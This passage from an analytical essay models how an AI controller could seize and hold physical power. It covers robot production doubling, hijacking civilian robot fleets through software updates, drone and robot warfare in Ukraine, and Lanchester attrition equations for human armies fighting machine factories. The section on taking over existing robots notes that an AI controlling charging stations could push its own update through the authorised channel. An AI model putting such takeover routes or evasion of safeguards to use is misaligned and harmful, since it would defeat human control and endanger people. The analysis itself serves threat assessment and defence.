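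The shorter end of both ranges depends on assumptions that don't suit human-level AI. Davidson and Hadshar divided their estimate by two to four because they assumed "superhumanly smart" AI would control the machines. Without that division, the first method gives two years. Human-level AI might still achieve some of the speedup, because the best-run firms today are about three times as productive as the average firm, and AI as good as their managers could spread their practices. Even assuming superhumanly smart AI, Davidson and Hadshar's final estimate for initial doubling times in the real world was "a few years", which is longer than their headline figure of about one year. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

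They also expected physical output to rise before robots took over the work. AI could direct human workers in real time, improve how whole firms are run and free office workers for manual jobs, which together might raise output about tenfold. That is a generous guess, but most of the increase requires only a lot of competent supervision, which human-level AI could provide.

### Ten doublings

Suppose a country makes 10,000 capable robots a year. To make 10 million a year, it has to multiply production by 1,000, which takes about ten doublings (2¹⁰ = 1,024). That takes ten years if production doubles every year, or five if it doubles every six months.

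| Doubling time | From 10,000 a year to 10 million | From 50,000 a year to 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5 years | 3.8 years |
| 1 year | 10 years | 7.6 years |
| 2 years | 20 years | 15 years |
| 6 years | 60 years | 46 years |

Humanoid production in 2026 is probably a little above 50,000, though few of those robots are capable in the sense that matters here. According to Counterpoint, shipments in the first half of the year were nearly four times those of a year earlier, so they doubled about every six months. Production of a physical machine is unlikely to grow that fast all the way to 10 million a year without automated factories, and the forecasts for 2030 already assume that growth will slow.

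Lee guesses that going from one capable humanoid to hundreds of millions would take 10 to 20 years, which is closer to Binder's view than it first appears. If production doubled every year, it would grow from 50,000 robots a year to about 100 million in 11 years, and makers would have built around 200 million in total. Binder's transition is faster mainly because existing factories could switch to making robots, so the first few doublings would not have to wait for new buildings.

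Exponential growth also makes the danger hard to see in time. If production doubles every year, a country that makes 10 million robots this year made only about 312,000 five years ago, and roughly half of all the robots it has ever made were built in the past year. People who judged the threat by the number of robots would have little time to react between finding it manageable and finding it overwhelming.

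### Objections to fast growth

The serious objections concern adoption, regulation, and the last few tasks that machines can't yet do, though Binder thought those tasks would not hold growth back.

Firms often take years to use a technology that already works. Binder accepts this but argues that it only delays the growth, and calls a few years of slow adoption a "rounding error" next to the uncertainty over whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. Binder also expects firms to take on AI workers more the way they hire skilled migrants than the way they once adopted cars or trains.

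This reply works for Binder's question of whether the explosion would happen, but less well for a war. If machine output doubles every year, a three-year delay means the controller starts the war with an eighth of the production it would otherwise have had. Binder's remark that a two-year head start means four times the production rests on the same arithmetic.

Binder argues that no single government can stop the growth, because factories would move to a neighbouring state or country and make it rich. Even if the United States and China agreed to stop it, they would have to keep every other country from building or importing the robots. That seems right about permanent bans. A temporary limit on how many general-purpose robots a country deploys is less ambitious, and it would matter if AI systems turned against people while it was in force. Rivalry between states would make such a limit harder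 to maintain, for the reasons Shulman gave about robot armies.

Both growth estimates also assume a peaceful economy in which nobody bombs substations, refuses to sell ore or hides spare parts, and every industry can buy whatever it needs from every other. A controller that had to fight for its factories would grow more slowly than either estimate, but one that waited to fight until the growth was over would avoid this delay.

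### Whether robots need better hands

The growth estimates depend on robots being able to do skilled manual work. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that current methods won't produce such robots. Companies train humanoids mostly on video of people at work or on recordings of people steering robots, and neither captures much of what a hand feels. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, with around 1,000 in each fingertip. Brooks described an experiment in which a person takes about four times as long to light a match once their fingertips are numbed. He thought that AI had mastered speech and images partly because engineers already had good ways to record them, and that nothing comparable exists for touch.

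Binder thinks the main obstacle to capable robots has been controlling them, rather than the hardware. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and others have built undersea structures and performed surgery by remote control. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers worked by a cable. If people can do this much with such poor hands, an equally capable AI should be able to as well. The hook example makes this argument look slightly stronger than it is, because the cable pulls on the wearer's shoulder and gives some sense of how hard the hook is gripping.

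The two views may both be right, because the person with numb fingers in Brooks's example did light the match, only slowly. Lack of touch may therefore make robots clumsy and slow at many jobs without making the jobs impossible. A company would reject a worker that took four times as long, but an AI that could build four times as many robots might accept that. Robots would still be unable to do some tasks, such as finding a loose connector by feel inside a machine, and leaving a few of those tasks undone can stop a factory.

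Evidence from workplaces fits both accounts. The International Federation of Robotics reported that most humanoid applications remain specialised and often need a person to steer the robot remotely. Where remote steering works, the robot's body must be good enough for that job, and the missing part is control, as Binder says. But the federation also listed robust manipulation and high maintenance costs among the problems that hold humanoids back. Its secretary general, Susanne Bieller, told Reuters that carmakers were testing humanoids in "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers" per plant, and that many buyers in 2025 wanted robots for research or for generating training data. However, AgiBot has put groups of its G2 model on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts, and UBTech raised its 2026 shipment target for its industrial Walker S series to 5,000, up from between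 2,000 and 3,000.

Batteries limit robot soldiers more than robot factory workers. Unitree's G1 runs for about two hours on a charge, according to the company's specification. A robot at a workbench can run from a cable or swap batteries at a nearby rack, so it could plausibly work around the clock. A robot on patrol with the G1's battery life would have to turn back after walking for an hour from its charger. Foot patrols would therefore need vehicles, charging points and guards for both.

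Much of what a force does in battle needs no hands. Cameras can watch a road, aircraft can strike, and vehicles can carry supplies or block a bridge. Hands matter more for support work such as loading, repairs, changing batteries and treating any human casualties on the controller's side. Engineers can remove the need for hands in some of this work. Binder points out that a robot arm can have a tool mounted directly on it instead of gripping one made for fingers. Standard ammunition containers and docking stations can also reduce the need for hands.

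Policing is harder to redesign for robots, because it takes place in buildings the controller didn't choose. To search a flat, a machine has to climb stairs, open doors and move furniture. To arrest someone without killing them, it has to hold a struggling body with carefully judged force. A controller whose robots had poor hands might therefore be much better at destroying a town than at governing one, unless it used people for searches and arrests.

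### Taking over robots that people already own

An AI might not have to build its first fleet of robots if it could take over existing ones. Vermeer and colleagues warned that a single software update or hack could put millions of robots under hostile control. They worried that many machines would share the same weakness, which a hostile state or an AI acting on its own could use to take over all of them at once. They considered only civilian robots in homes, streets and workplaces, not those that states build for war.

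Most of the harms they describe don't require dexterity. Hijacked cars could block highways, and drones could crash into crowds. In their largest example, a coordinated attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach disrupts a third of US container shipping capacity, while driverless vehicles keep emergency services away. Repairs might be slow, because robots would have taken over much of the maintenance, leaving few people trained to do it.

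They considered the worst combination to be free movement, skilled hands and an onboard computer powerful enough to run human-level AI. Without that computer, a seized robot depends on instructions from elsewhere and becomes much less useful if people cut the link. A sudden seizure in 2026 could cause a great deal of damage, but it would not give the attacker a workforce, because very few robots yet have all three features.

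AgiBot and Unitree shipped about three-quarters of the world's humanoids in the first half of 2026, which makes a seizure easier because an attacker who controlled the two companies' updates could reach most of the new robots. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) put AgiBot's total production at 20,000 by September. Having so many similar robots could also help people, because a shared fault would disable them together.

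The safeguards that Vermeer and colleagues suggest mostly limit what a hijacker would gain. Makers could leave out hands, sensors and computing power that a robot doesn't need for its job. Governments could keep human-level AI out of robot controllers, ban weapons on civilian robots and require a receiver that shuts a machine down safely. They could also allow updates only over a cable at an authorised charging station, so that nobody could change a whole fleet by radio while it was working. Vermeer and colleagues concede that most of these limits cost money, because the abilities that make a robot dangerous are also the ones buyers want.

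These measures would help most against an outsider who breaks in. They would help less in the late-stage scenario Shulman described, where companies have already handed robot maintenance to AI. An AI that controlled the charging stations could install its own update through the authorised cable.

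## What the war in Ukraine shows about machine forces

Most of the robots fighting in Ukraine have no hands. Both armies rely on small, cheap drones that a pilot either flies into a target or uses to drop explosives on it. By late 2026 Ukraine was also sending out ground robots, uncrewed land vehicles that an operator usually steers from a distance, about 1,000 times a day. The war is probably the best evidence on what machines can do to human soldiers and where machines still need people, although most of the numbers come from one of the two governments fighting it.

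### Casualties from drones

Drones killed or wounded 302,000 Russian troops between 1 January and 25 October 2026, about 1,000 a day, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine’s drones have inflicted over 300,000 russian casualties* (2026). Ukrainian units record each hit on video in DELTA, their software for sharing battlefield information, and the defence technology organisation Brave1 verifies it. Verified hits earn the unit points to exchange for drones, ground robots and jamming equipment.

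The points give soldiers a good reason to film every success, so this is probably a fuller record than most armies have kept in wartime, but they also encourage soldiers to claim doubtful hits. Video makes it hard to invent a casualty, but two crews might film the same wounded man, and a drone pilot often can't tell how badly someone is hurt. The ministry's wording has also shifted. In June the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The Defence Forces of Ukraine have hit more than 800,000 enemy targets* (2026) gave a total of about 167,000 "killed or seriously wounded". That total fits the monthly figures from October, but by then the ministry was describing them simply as killed or wounded.

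Other errors make the count too low. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Drone Strikes Hit Up to 100,000 Russian Troops in Late 2025* (2026) gives the example of a drone that flies into a dugout with seven soldiers inside. If nobody films the bodies, the strike doesn't count.

There is no good Russian figure to compare with these. Zavadska, in *General Staff*, noted that both countries rarely publish their own losses. The closest check is a separate estimate by Ukraine's General Staff of Russians killed and wounded from all causes. ArmyInform's *1,060 troops, a tank and six AFVs* (2025) put that estimate at 1,060 for one day at the end of November 2025. UNITED24 Media's monthly figures imply that drones alone hit about 870 Russians a day that November and 1,065 a day in December. One day is a poor match for a monthly average, but if both counts were right, drones would have caused about four-fifths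 of Russian casualties in November and practically all of them in December. It seems more likely that the two offices count differently.

*Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister earlier in 2026, credits drones with over 95 percent of strikes. The ministry's figure in June was over 90 percent of targets hit. Both shares probably overstate the role of drones somewhat, because drones film what they hit and artillery shells don't. They also include many targets other than soldiers. By June, drone units had recorded over 800,000 strikes, about five for every casualty.

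Russian accounts agree that drones are deadly. CBS News' *Some Russian soldiers last just minutes on front lines against Ukraine's drones* (2026) cites an estimate by Russian military bloggers that soldiers who reach certain parts of the front live for 20 to 35 minutes on average. The bloggers must be describing a few very exposed places, because if every Russian soldier at the front lasted that long, and Russia lost 1,000 a day, only about 20 would be there at any moment.

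The table lists the monthly casualties alongside two other official counts: missions by Ukraine's ground robots, and Russian ground robots struck by Ukrainian drones. The mission counts come from UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*, except October's, which comes from Farrell (2026), *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*. The strike counts come from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *More than 3,000 russian UGVs struck by drones* (2026).

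| 2026 | Russian troops killed or wounded by drones | Ukrainian ground robot missions | Russian ground robots struck |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 29,572 | 7,511 | 460 |
| February | 26,204 | 7,960 | 293 |
| March | 33,989 | 9,072 | 215 |
| April | 33,961 | 11,028 | 223 |
| May | 30,548 | 14,059 | 323 |
| June | 27,072 | 16,664 | 370 |
| July | 30,272 | 19,940 | 456 |
| August | 29,554 | 25,143 | 511 |
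| September | 32,739 | – | Nearly 200 by mid-month |
| October | 27,829 (to the 25th) | 31,398 | – |

Russian casualties from drones doubled in the second half of 2025, from 16,262 in July to 33,019 in December, and then stopped rising. Yet in 2026 the ministry contracted for four times as many drones as the year before. Some of those drones may not have arrived yet. Russian soldiers may also have become better at hiding, or Russia may only be able to send a limited number forward each month, which would leave extra drones without targets. It isn't clear which of these matters most, but doubling the number of drones evidently doesn't always double the number of people killed.

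### How many machines each side has

By October, Ukrainian troops had ordered over 590,000 drones that year through the points market, which is only one of their sources. Axe (2026) wrote in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* that Ukraine builds ground robots by the tens of thousands. World shipments of humanoids are in the same range, but a ground robot is far simpler, often little more than a motorised cart with a camera and a radio.

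Russian output is harder to estimate, but Ukrainian claims about Russian losses give a rough minimum. UK Defence Journal's *Ukraine says 260,000 Russian drones neutralised this year* (2026) reported the Ukrainian defence ministry's count of engagements between January and 11 August, which comes to nearly 1,200 a day. Russia presumably launched many more, because some drones hit their targets or crashed on their own. Engagements with multirotor drones rose from 14,071 in June to 19,945 in July, according to the ministry's *Ukrainian defenders have neutralized over 260,000 enemy UAVs*. An AI controller that fought at this intensity would have to replace more than 1,000 drones every day.

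### Robots that carry supplies

Drones watch the area near the front so closely that ordinary vehicles can no longer drive there, as Farrell explains, so soldiers used to carry supplies the last part of the way on their backs. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) cites cases of soldiers walking as far as 25 kilometres to reach or leave their positions. Ground robots took over much of this work. In Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade, their deliveries rose from 30 tons a month in January 2025 to 300 tons a month a year later. About 95 percent of that brigade's robot tasks were supply or evacuation, and only 2 percent were combat.

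Robot missions across the army roughly quadrupled between January and October 2026. Most of the increase in the first half of the year came from more units using robots. Censor.NET's *UGVs have carried out more than 50,000 evacuation and delivery missions* (2026) reported that the number of such units had grown from 117 to 230. If those figures are for January and May, the average unit ran about 60 missions a month at both dates.

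Ukraine had a pressing reason to automate because it was short of infantry. *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) reported in February that front-line units often had only 50 to 60 percent of the soldiers they were supposed to have. In some sectors, at most 12 fighters were holding 5 to 10 kilometres of front. Machines and a few crews covered the gaps.

Losing a robot also matters so little that commanders will accept losses they would never accept in people. Bidochko describes a soldier trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. Russian fire or the terrain destroyed six robots on their way to him, and the seventh travelled 64 kilometres and brought him back alive. An AI controller could accept such losses everywhere, because it would lose only machines.

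### Positions that machines held or destroyed

In the best-known case of a robot holding ground, Ukrainian soldiers mounted a heavy machine gun on a ground robot made by DevDroid and left it at a front-line position in place of infantry. It stayed there for 45 consecutive days, according to Euromaidan Press' *Frontline report*. The operators sat under cover elsewhere and watched through a thermal camera, so they could see Russians approaching in complete darkness. They used the gun to stop movement near the position and beat back several assaults, and no Ukrainian was killed or hurt there.

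The account comes from a Ukrainian outlet that obviously favors its own side, and it doesn't give the number or size of the Russian attacks. But the basic claim is believable, because guarding a strip of ground with a fixed gun takes a camera, a trigger and long periods of waiting, but no dexterity. The robot replaced the soldiers in the trench, though soldiers behind it must still have brought ammunition and fresh batteries during those six weeks.

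Attacks without infantry also depend on many people. Khartiia, a corps of Ukraine's National Guard, sent a ground robot, explosive drones and other strike drones against a Russian stronghold, destroying it and an ammunition store and killing the soldiers inside. Militarnyi's *Lava Regiment Carried Out Fully Robotized Operation to Eliminate Russian Forces* reported that no Ukrainian soldier was on the battlefield but that, according to the corps, dozens of planners, scouts, operators, engineers, mechanics and signallers supported the machines.

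During Operation Vivaldi, a Ukrainian offensive near the town of Lyman in September and October 2026, the Third Army Corps used robots with grenade launchers to clear Russian shelters. According to *New Vivaldi tactic* (Mukhina, 2026), the robots fired and then blew themselves up inside. The robots destroyed a position, which is easier than occupying one. A robot that has blown itself up can't guard the position, so another machine or a soldier has to move in.

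### The assault by 28 armed robots

On 6 November 2026 Ukrainian media reported the largest ground robot attack so far, in which the Third Army Corps sent 28 armed robots and no infantry against positions of Russia's 144th Motor Rifle Division near Lyman. 24 Канал's *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов* (2026) gives the fullest account. Eighteen of the robots carried two Swedish anti-tank launchers each, two carried American automatic grenade launchers to suppress the defenders, and eight carried explosives to detonate in the trenches.

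The attack failed. According to 24 Канал's *Тривожний дзвіночок* (2026), Russian reconnaissance spotted the robots on their way, and Russian crews stopped them with drones that drop bombs and with FPV drones, which a pilot steers through a live video feed. Russian military bloggers called the attack an "alarm bell", which is what the title means, even though their side had won.

Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* shows that all of these details come from Russian Telegram channels. Russians had a reason to exaggerate the size of an attack they had beaten, but less reason to invent one that worried them. Neither outlet reported how many of the 28 robots survived or how close any came to the trenches.

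Crewed assaults on the same front have also failed, so the Ukrainian defeat doesn't show that robots are worse at attacking than people. Defence Blog's *Ukraine repels mass Russian assault near Lyman* describes a Russian attack on 19 March with more than 500 infantry, over 100 motorcycles and buggies, and 28 armoured vehicles. The Third Army Corps said it collapsed within four hours. Any attacker who crosses open ground under enemy drones is vulnerable, but the Ukrainian robot attack risked no infantry. Axe argued that the defeat won't matter much, because Ukraine can build more robots and the next 28 might get through. That may be too optimistic, since Russia can also build more drones, and a small flying drone is probably cheaper than the armed vehicle it destroys.

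The result still matters for a conflict between people and an AI controller because Russian pilots stopped the robots with machines of their own, while soldiers with rifles and machine guns did not stop them.

### Two tallies of destroyed robots

Ukrainian figures for Russian ground robot losses contradict one another. *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that claim alongside the General Staff's total, which was 3,213 from 2022 to 23 November 2026. Russia can't have lost more robots in 11 months than in the nearly five years that include them.

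The counts most likely differ because they measure different things. The larger count, from DELTA, covers robots that drones "struck", including ones they only knocked out. Russian mechanics can repair some of those and send them back, and Ukrainian drones can then hit them again. A hit may not even stop a robot. In March 2026 a Russian drone struck a Ukrainian ground robot on a 12-hour trip to fetch a wounded soldier near Pokrovsk, and the robot briefly lost contact with its operator. Russia could fairly have counted it as struck, but according to Bidochko it brought the soldier back alive.

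Both Ukrainian counts are of the same kind of machine. Their totals differ by about 800, but the real discrepancy is far larger because the smaller total covers four extra years. The casualty figures could easily contain errors of similar size. The broad picture of very heavy losses to drones still holds, but any precise loss rate is suspect. The ministry publishes missions for Ukraine's robots and losses for Russia's, so nobody can work out from these figures how many trips a robot on either side survives.

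### How the machines work and how they fail

Most of these machines depend on a link to a person. The pilot of an FPV drone sits in a shelter some kilometres away, watches the drone's camera feed and steers it by radio. A jammer broadcasts noise on the same frequencies, so the pilot loses the picture, the controls or both. Pilots change frequencies, jammer operators follow, and each side has to keep modifying its equipment.

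Radio also fails without jamming, because hills and trees block the signal. A drone loses contact most easily in its last seconds, when it drops close to the ground, and ground robots have this problem for the whole trip. 24 Канал named jamming as the main obstacle to larger robot assaults, because a vehicle on the ground has to communicate through terrain and vegetation. It suggested fibre-optic control or some onboard AI.

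A machine under fibre-optic control unreels a hair-thin glass cable that carries video and commands, so jammers cannot interfere with them. But the reel takes up weight that could have gone to explosives or battery, the cable can snag or break, and its length limits the machine's range.

With onboard guidance, the pilot marks a target on the screen, and software in the drone tracks it and steers towards it over the last stretch, even if the link fails. The pilot still finds the target and decides to attack it. The software can lose track of the target in smoke or bad light, or when a soldier ducks behind a wall.

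Cameras are also useless in fog. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research group, described in its *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 11, 2025* (2025) how Russian soldiers waited for weather in which Ukrainian drones couldn't fly, then advanced in small groups on foot or by motorcycle. Larger attacks timed for bad weather have been less successful. Ukrinform's *Defense forces repel massive Russian assault in Lyman area* reported that Ukrainian troops crushed one of them. ISW's assessment of November 15, 2025 argued that a defence which depends on any one type of weapon can be exploited, and that traditional weapons are not obsolete.

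Batteries and repairs limit the machines on clear days too. A small drone can fly for only a short time, and a ground robot whose battery dies on the way back is stranded where it is most at risk. Bidochko reports that mines, rifle fire and rough terrain often destroy ground robots. People charge the batteries, load the cargo and repair the machines that return. Farrell reports that almost every Ukrainian brigade now has a company or battalion for ground robots.

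### How much is autonomous

People still steer nearly all of these machines and choose their targets. The 45-day machine gun and the explosive robots all had operators. UNITED24 Media counted "dozens" of assault missions by ground robots and describes the vehicles as remotely operated.

A few systems go further. In July 2026 an uncrewed boat landed a ground robot on the Russian-held Kinburn Spit, where it engaged targets with a machine gun and what Bidochko calls an AI-assisted targeting system. That description could mean that software fired the gun, or equally that it marked possible targets for an operator to choose from. In September Ukraine also began using heavy drones to carry attack robots more than 10 kilometres behind Russian lines, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Makes World-First Airborne Robot Assault Behind Russian Lines During Counteroffensive*. 24 Канал wrote that these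 robots then travel autonomously to their targets, but even if that is literally true, people had assigned the targets.

One Russian weapon, the Geran-2, has become less autonomous. This Iranian-designed long-range attack drone originally flew by itself to coordinates its crew entered before launch. Russian developers have since changed its communications so people can pilot it in real time, according to a Kremlin-affiliated blogger whom ISW cited in its *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 29, 2025* (2025). A pilot can chase a moving target and change plans mid-flight. The Russians evidently thought these abilities were worth the risk of depending on a link that Ukraine can jam.

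The ministry's monthly casualty figures don't separate hits by drones under full human control from hits that used onboard guidance, so they can't show how well machines fight when nobody is steering.

### What would carry over to a war against an AI controller

Human-level AI could readily take over the drone pilots' work. Pilots fly remotely by video at a screen, their work is easy to record for training, and one good AI pilot could be copied to every drone in the fleet. Drones should therefore be able to inflict losses like those in the table without human pilots. The losses might be worse, since an AI controller would not have to find and train a person for every pilot's seat, as Ukraine does.

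AI pilots in a distant data centre would depend on a link that people can jam. Running the AI inside each drone would largely avoid this, but each would then need a chip powerful enough to run it. That would raise the price of drones, which both armies use up by the thousand. Simple software that can follow a tank needs much less computing than a human-level AI that can tell a combatant from a civilian.

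The mechanics, loaders and battery crews would be harder to replace, because they work with their hands. Mykola Zinkevych, who commands a Ukrainian ground robot unit, said that in Operation Vivaldi robots took on up to 80 percent of supply and 90 percent of the evacuation of wounded, replacing about 6,000 infantry. His job gives him reason to be enthusiastic, but even by his figures people still did at least a fifth of the supply work, and they also repaired the robots. No army in Ukraine has fought without human crews, so the war can't show whether a force of machines alone could keep operating for a month.

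The side that has to advance would be at a disadvantage, and in an attempt to retake control that would mostly be people, because the AI controller could wait near its factories and data centres. Fedorov said in February that Russia was losing 156 soldiers for every square kilometre it gained in the Donetsk region, and that further advance would become impossible above 200. At 156 per square kilometre, taking an industrial district of 100 square kilometres would mean 15,600 casualties. But attackers with good machines can lose far fewer soldiers for the same ground. The Third Army Corps regained more than 176 square kilometres in Operation Vivaldi. At the Russian rate it would have suffered over 27,000 casualties, which is hard to reconcile with a successful offensive by one corps.

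People would therefore need a steady supply of their own drones. Ukraine and Russia both have factories that the enemy does not control, and both get help from abroad. The launchers on the 28 robots were Swedish and American, and both sides have used many Chinese parts in their drones. If an AI controller held power in only one country, people there might get drones from neighbours, as Ukraine does. If it also controlled the plants that make most of the world's motors and batteries, human fighters would be worse supplied than either army in Ukraine has been, and they would be facing drones, which have killed or wounded 1,000 Russians a day.

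## Attrition models of armies against replaceable machines

An army fighting an AI controller would have to destroy machines faster than factories could replace them. A rough estimate of how large that army would have to be can come from a Lanchester model, a pair of equations that give each side's losses based on the other side's size and effectiveness. The English engineer Frederick Lanchester published the equations in 1916, a year after the Russian officer Mikhail Osipov proposed very similar ones.

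### The square law and the linear law

Let H be the number of human soldiers and R the number of robots. Each robot puts *a* soldiers out of action per day, and each soldier destroys *b* robots per day. If everyone can see the enemy and aim, the daily changes in H and R are

dH/dt = −aR

dR/dt = −bH

To see who wins, compare bH² with aR². During the battle, bH² changes at the rate 2bH × (−aR), and aR² changes at the rate 2aR × (−bH). Both rates equal −2abHR, so the difference between the two quantities never changes:

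bH² − aR² = constant

Under Lanchester's square law, if people start with the larger quantity, the constant is positive. H can then never reach zero, because the left side would be −aR², which can't be positive. So the robots run out first.

Extra soldiers do more damage and also give the robots more opponents to defeat, so doubling an army's numbers quadruples its strength, while doubling each soldier's effectiveness only doubles it. If 100,000 robots face a million soldiers, they are outnumbered ten to one, so each robot has to be 100 times as effective as a soldier for the two sides to be equally strong.

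Lanchester also derived a linear law, in which numbers count only once. It applies to hand-to-hand fighting, where the battle is a series of duels and a crowd can't all reach the same opponent. It also applies to unaimed fire, such as shelling a wood where the enemy is hiding. Shells hit more people when there are more people in the wood, so losses depend on both sides' numbers:

dH/dt = −aRH

dR/dt = −bRH

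Here *a* and *b* are loss rates for each pair of opponents. Dividing the first equation by the second gives dH/dR = a/b. The humans therefore lose a/b soldiers for every robot they destroy, however large either army is, and bH − aR stays constant. Under this law, 100,000 robots match a million soldiers if each robot is only ten times as effective as a soldier.

People would benefit from the square law only if they could all fight at once. *Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) gives the example of a small force fighting an enemy that has twice as many units, each one-third as effective. The small force loses to the whole enemy army, but if it can fight the two halves one after the other, it wins with nearly 60 percent of its units left. In the same way, if the million soldiers attacked in ten separate waves of 100,000, robots ten times as effective as the soldiers could match them. Local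 uprisings that broke out one after another would waste most of the human advantage in numbers.

Even a united army can be too big to use all its strength. MacKay describes a small, technically superior force that always has targets while most of its many enemies have none, so the early fighting is closer to the linear law. *On a stochastic version of Lanchester's model of combat* (2019) includes this effect in its equations, so that small groups follow the square law and very large ones the linear law.

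How analysts count machines also affects their estimates of an army's strength. Powell's *Estimating Trajectories in Attritional Warfare*, which models the war in Ukraine, counts an armoured vehicle as 10 soldiers. MacKay argues that this kind of weighting is incorrect because it confuses numbers with effectiveness. In his example, a force has 1,000 troops and 20 tanks, and each tank counts as 30 troops. Squaring the resulting total of 1,600 gives a strength of 2.56 million, but multiplying the average effectiveness by the square of the actual 1,020 units gives 1.63 million. Counting a good robot as 30 soldiers would overrate the robot army in the same way.

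### Adding robot factories

Now suppose the controller's factories deliver *p* new robots every day. The soldiers' equation stays the same, and the robots' equation becomes

dR/dt = p − bH

It takes p/b soldiers just to destroy new machines as they arrive. Only the surplus, K = H − p/b, reduces the fleet. Since p/b is fixed, K falls exactly as fast as H does, by aR a day, and the robots' equation turns into dR/dt = −bK. These are Lanchester's original equations with K in place of H, so people win if, at the start,

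√b (H − p/b) > √a R

or, rearranged, if H is greater than p/b + √(a/b) × R.

Suppose, for illustration, that *a* is 0.04 and *b* is 0.01, so that a robot puts a soldier out of action every 25 days and a soldier destroys a robot every 100 days. With 100,000 initial robots, √(a/b) × R is 200,000 soldiers. If factories make 5,000 robots a day, p/b adds 500,000, so people need over 700,000 soldiers to win. If factories make 20,000 a day, people need over 2.2 million.

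| Case | Soldiers needed |
|---|---|
| 5,000 robots a day | 700,000 |
| Production halved to 2,500 a day | 450,000 |
| Starting fleet halved to 50,000 | 600,000 |
| Robots half as effective (a = 0.02) | 641,000 |
| Soldiers twice as effective (b = 0.02) | 391,000 |
| 20,000 robots a day | 2,200,000 |
| Production halved to 10,000 a day | 1,200,000 |

Halving production reduces the number of soldiers required far more than destroying half the existing fleet does, and the reduction is larger when production is higher. Better weapons against robots reduce the requirement even more, because they lower both of its terms. Armour and shelters, which reduce *a*, help much less and cannot bring the requirement below p/b.

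These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows *a* or *b* for a war like this. An output of 5,000 machines a day is high, about three times the rate at which companies installed industrial robots in 2025. But *b* may be too favourable to people. Ukraine reported engaging nearly 1,200 Russian drones a day in 2026. *Who is going to run out of men sooner* (Aris, 2026) reports Powell's estimate that Ukraine's effective force was down to between 320,000 and 380,000 by May. That is about 0.0034 drones engaged per soldier per day, a third of the example's *b*. At that rate, people would need nearly 1.5 million soldiers to keep up with 5,000 new machines a day. The comparison is rough, because Ukraine can't engage more drones than Russia sends and many of its soldiers do other jobs.

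A losing army could look successful for weeks. If 650,000 soldiers faced 100,000 robots and factories built 5,000 more each day, the army would cut the fleet to about 66,000 in the first seven weeks but lose 150,000 soldiers. The remaining 500,000 would be just enough to destroy robots as fast as the factories built them. From then on the fleet would grow, and the army would be gone about five months after the start. An army of 750,000 would destroy the whole fleet in 55 days and lose 100,000 soldiers, but 500,000 of the survivors would have to keep fighting newly built robots until someone stopped the factories.

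Timing also matters because, in this model, any advantage grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7) every 1/√(ab) days, which is 50 days in the example. Help that arrives *t* days late is worth only e^(−t/50) as much. Halving production saves the human side 250,000 soldiers if it happens on the first day, but only about 41,000 if it happens on day 90.

### Recruits, training and willingness to fight

Human armies also replace their losses. The replacement rate is the number of new soldiers or machines that reach the fight each day. Cazalet (2026) argues in *Breaking the Russian combat power floor* that Russia's losses matter less than whether it can replace them faster than they accumulate. In the example, one more recruit per day helps the humans as much as 50 more soldiers at the start, and they need 100 more soldiers at the start to offset each additional robot per day.

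Russia signed up 30,200 soldiers in November 2026, or about 1,000 a day, according to *Putin struggles to replenish huge troop losses* (Cole, 2026). Recruitment at that rate would lower the number of soldiers needed at the start from 700,000 to 650,000 if the recruits could fight at once. If they first trained for three months, it would lower that number by only about 8,000. A new robot could fight without this delay because its software is copied in.

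*The Attritional Art of War*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, argues that a civilian with a three-month course can't do the job of a sergeant who has served for seven years. The Soviet Union built a large pool of semi-trained reserves by putting young men through two years of service. Countries that still have conscription would be better placed than those with small professional armies, at least in the first months.

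Recruits also have to be willing. Cole reports that Russia had signed up 327,000 people in 2026, 12 percent fewer than by the same point in 2025, even though the average signing bonus had risen 31 percent to $20,200. The bonus is more than the price of a Unitree G1 humanoid, though a G1 can't do a soldier's job. Saillofest (2026), in *L'armée russe a-t-elle assez d'hommes pour continuer la guerre ?*, found that in every month since May, Russia had lost more men than it recruited.

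Ukraine relies more on conscription and has also had trouble finding and keeping soldiers. Aris reports that attacks on its enlistment officers rose from 5 in all of 2022 to 117 in the first four months of 2026, and that experts put the number of deserters at around 250,000. Outside estimates of Ukraine's monthly intake of soldiers range from 15,000 to 30,000.

In Lanchester's equations, both sides can fight to the last unit, but real armies usually stop long before that. Turchin (2023), in *Empirically Testing Predictions of an Attrition Warfare Model*, estimated the point at which states give up, using wars that lasted over two years and in which the losing side suffered more than 100,000 casualties. The losing side's battle deaths had a median of 2.65 percent of its population. For Ukraine, whose government held territory with about 28 million people, that would be 741,000 deaths.

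The values run from 0.6 percent for South Korea in the Korean War to 4.43 percent for Germany in the Second World War, a wider range than Turchin's description of them as clustered "reasonably tightly" suggests. He also chose only long and bloody wars, which left out states that gave up early. People might hold out longer than any country on his list if they expected extermination, or stop much sooner if the controller offered them a comfortable life.

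Robots don't lose the will to fight as losses mount, and this may be a bigger advantage than their marksmanship. RAND's *Ukraine's Winning Strategy Against Russia* (2026) argues that Ukraine could win despite its smaller population by breaking Russia's will to fight, and cites the collapse of the German army in 1918 as a precedent. People fighting machines couldn't hope for such a collapse, so they would have to destroy the robots, stop the factories or persuade the AI controller to give up.

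### Fighters who hide

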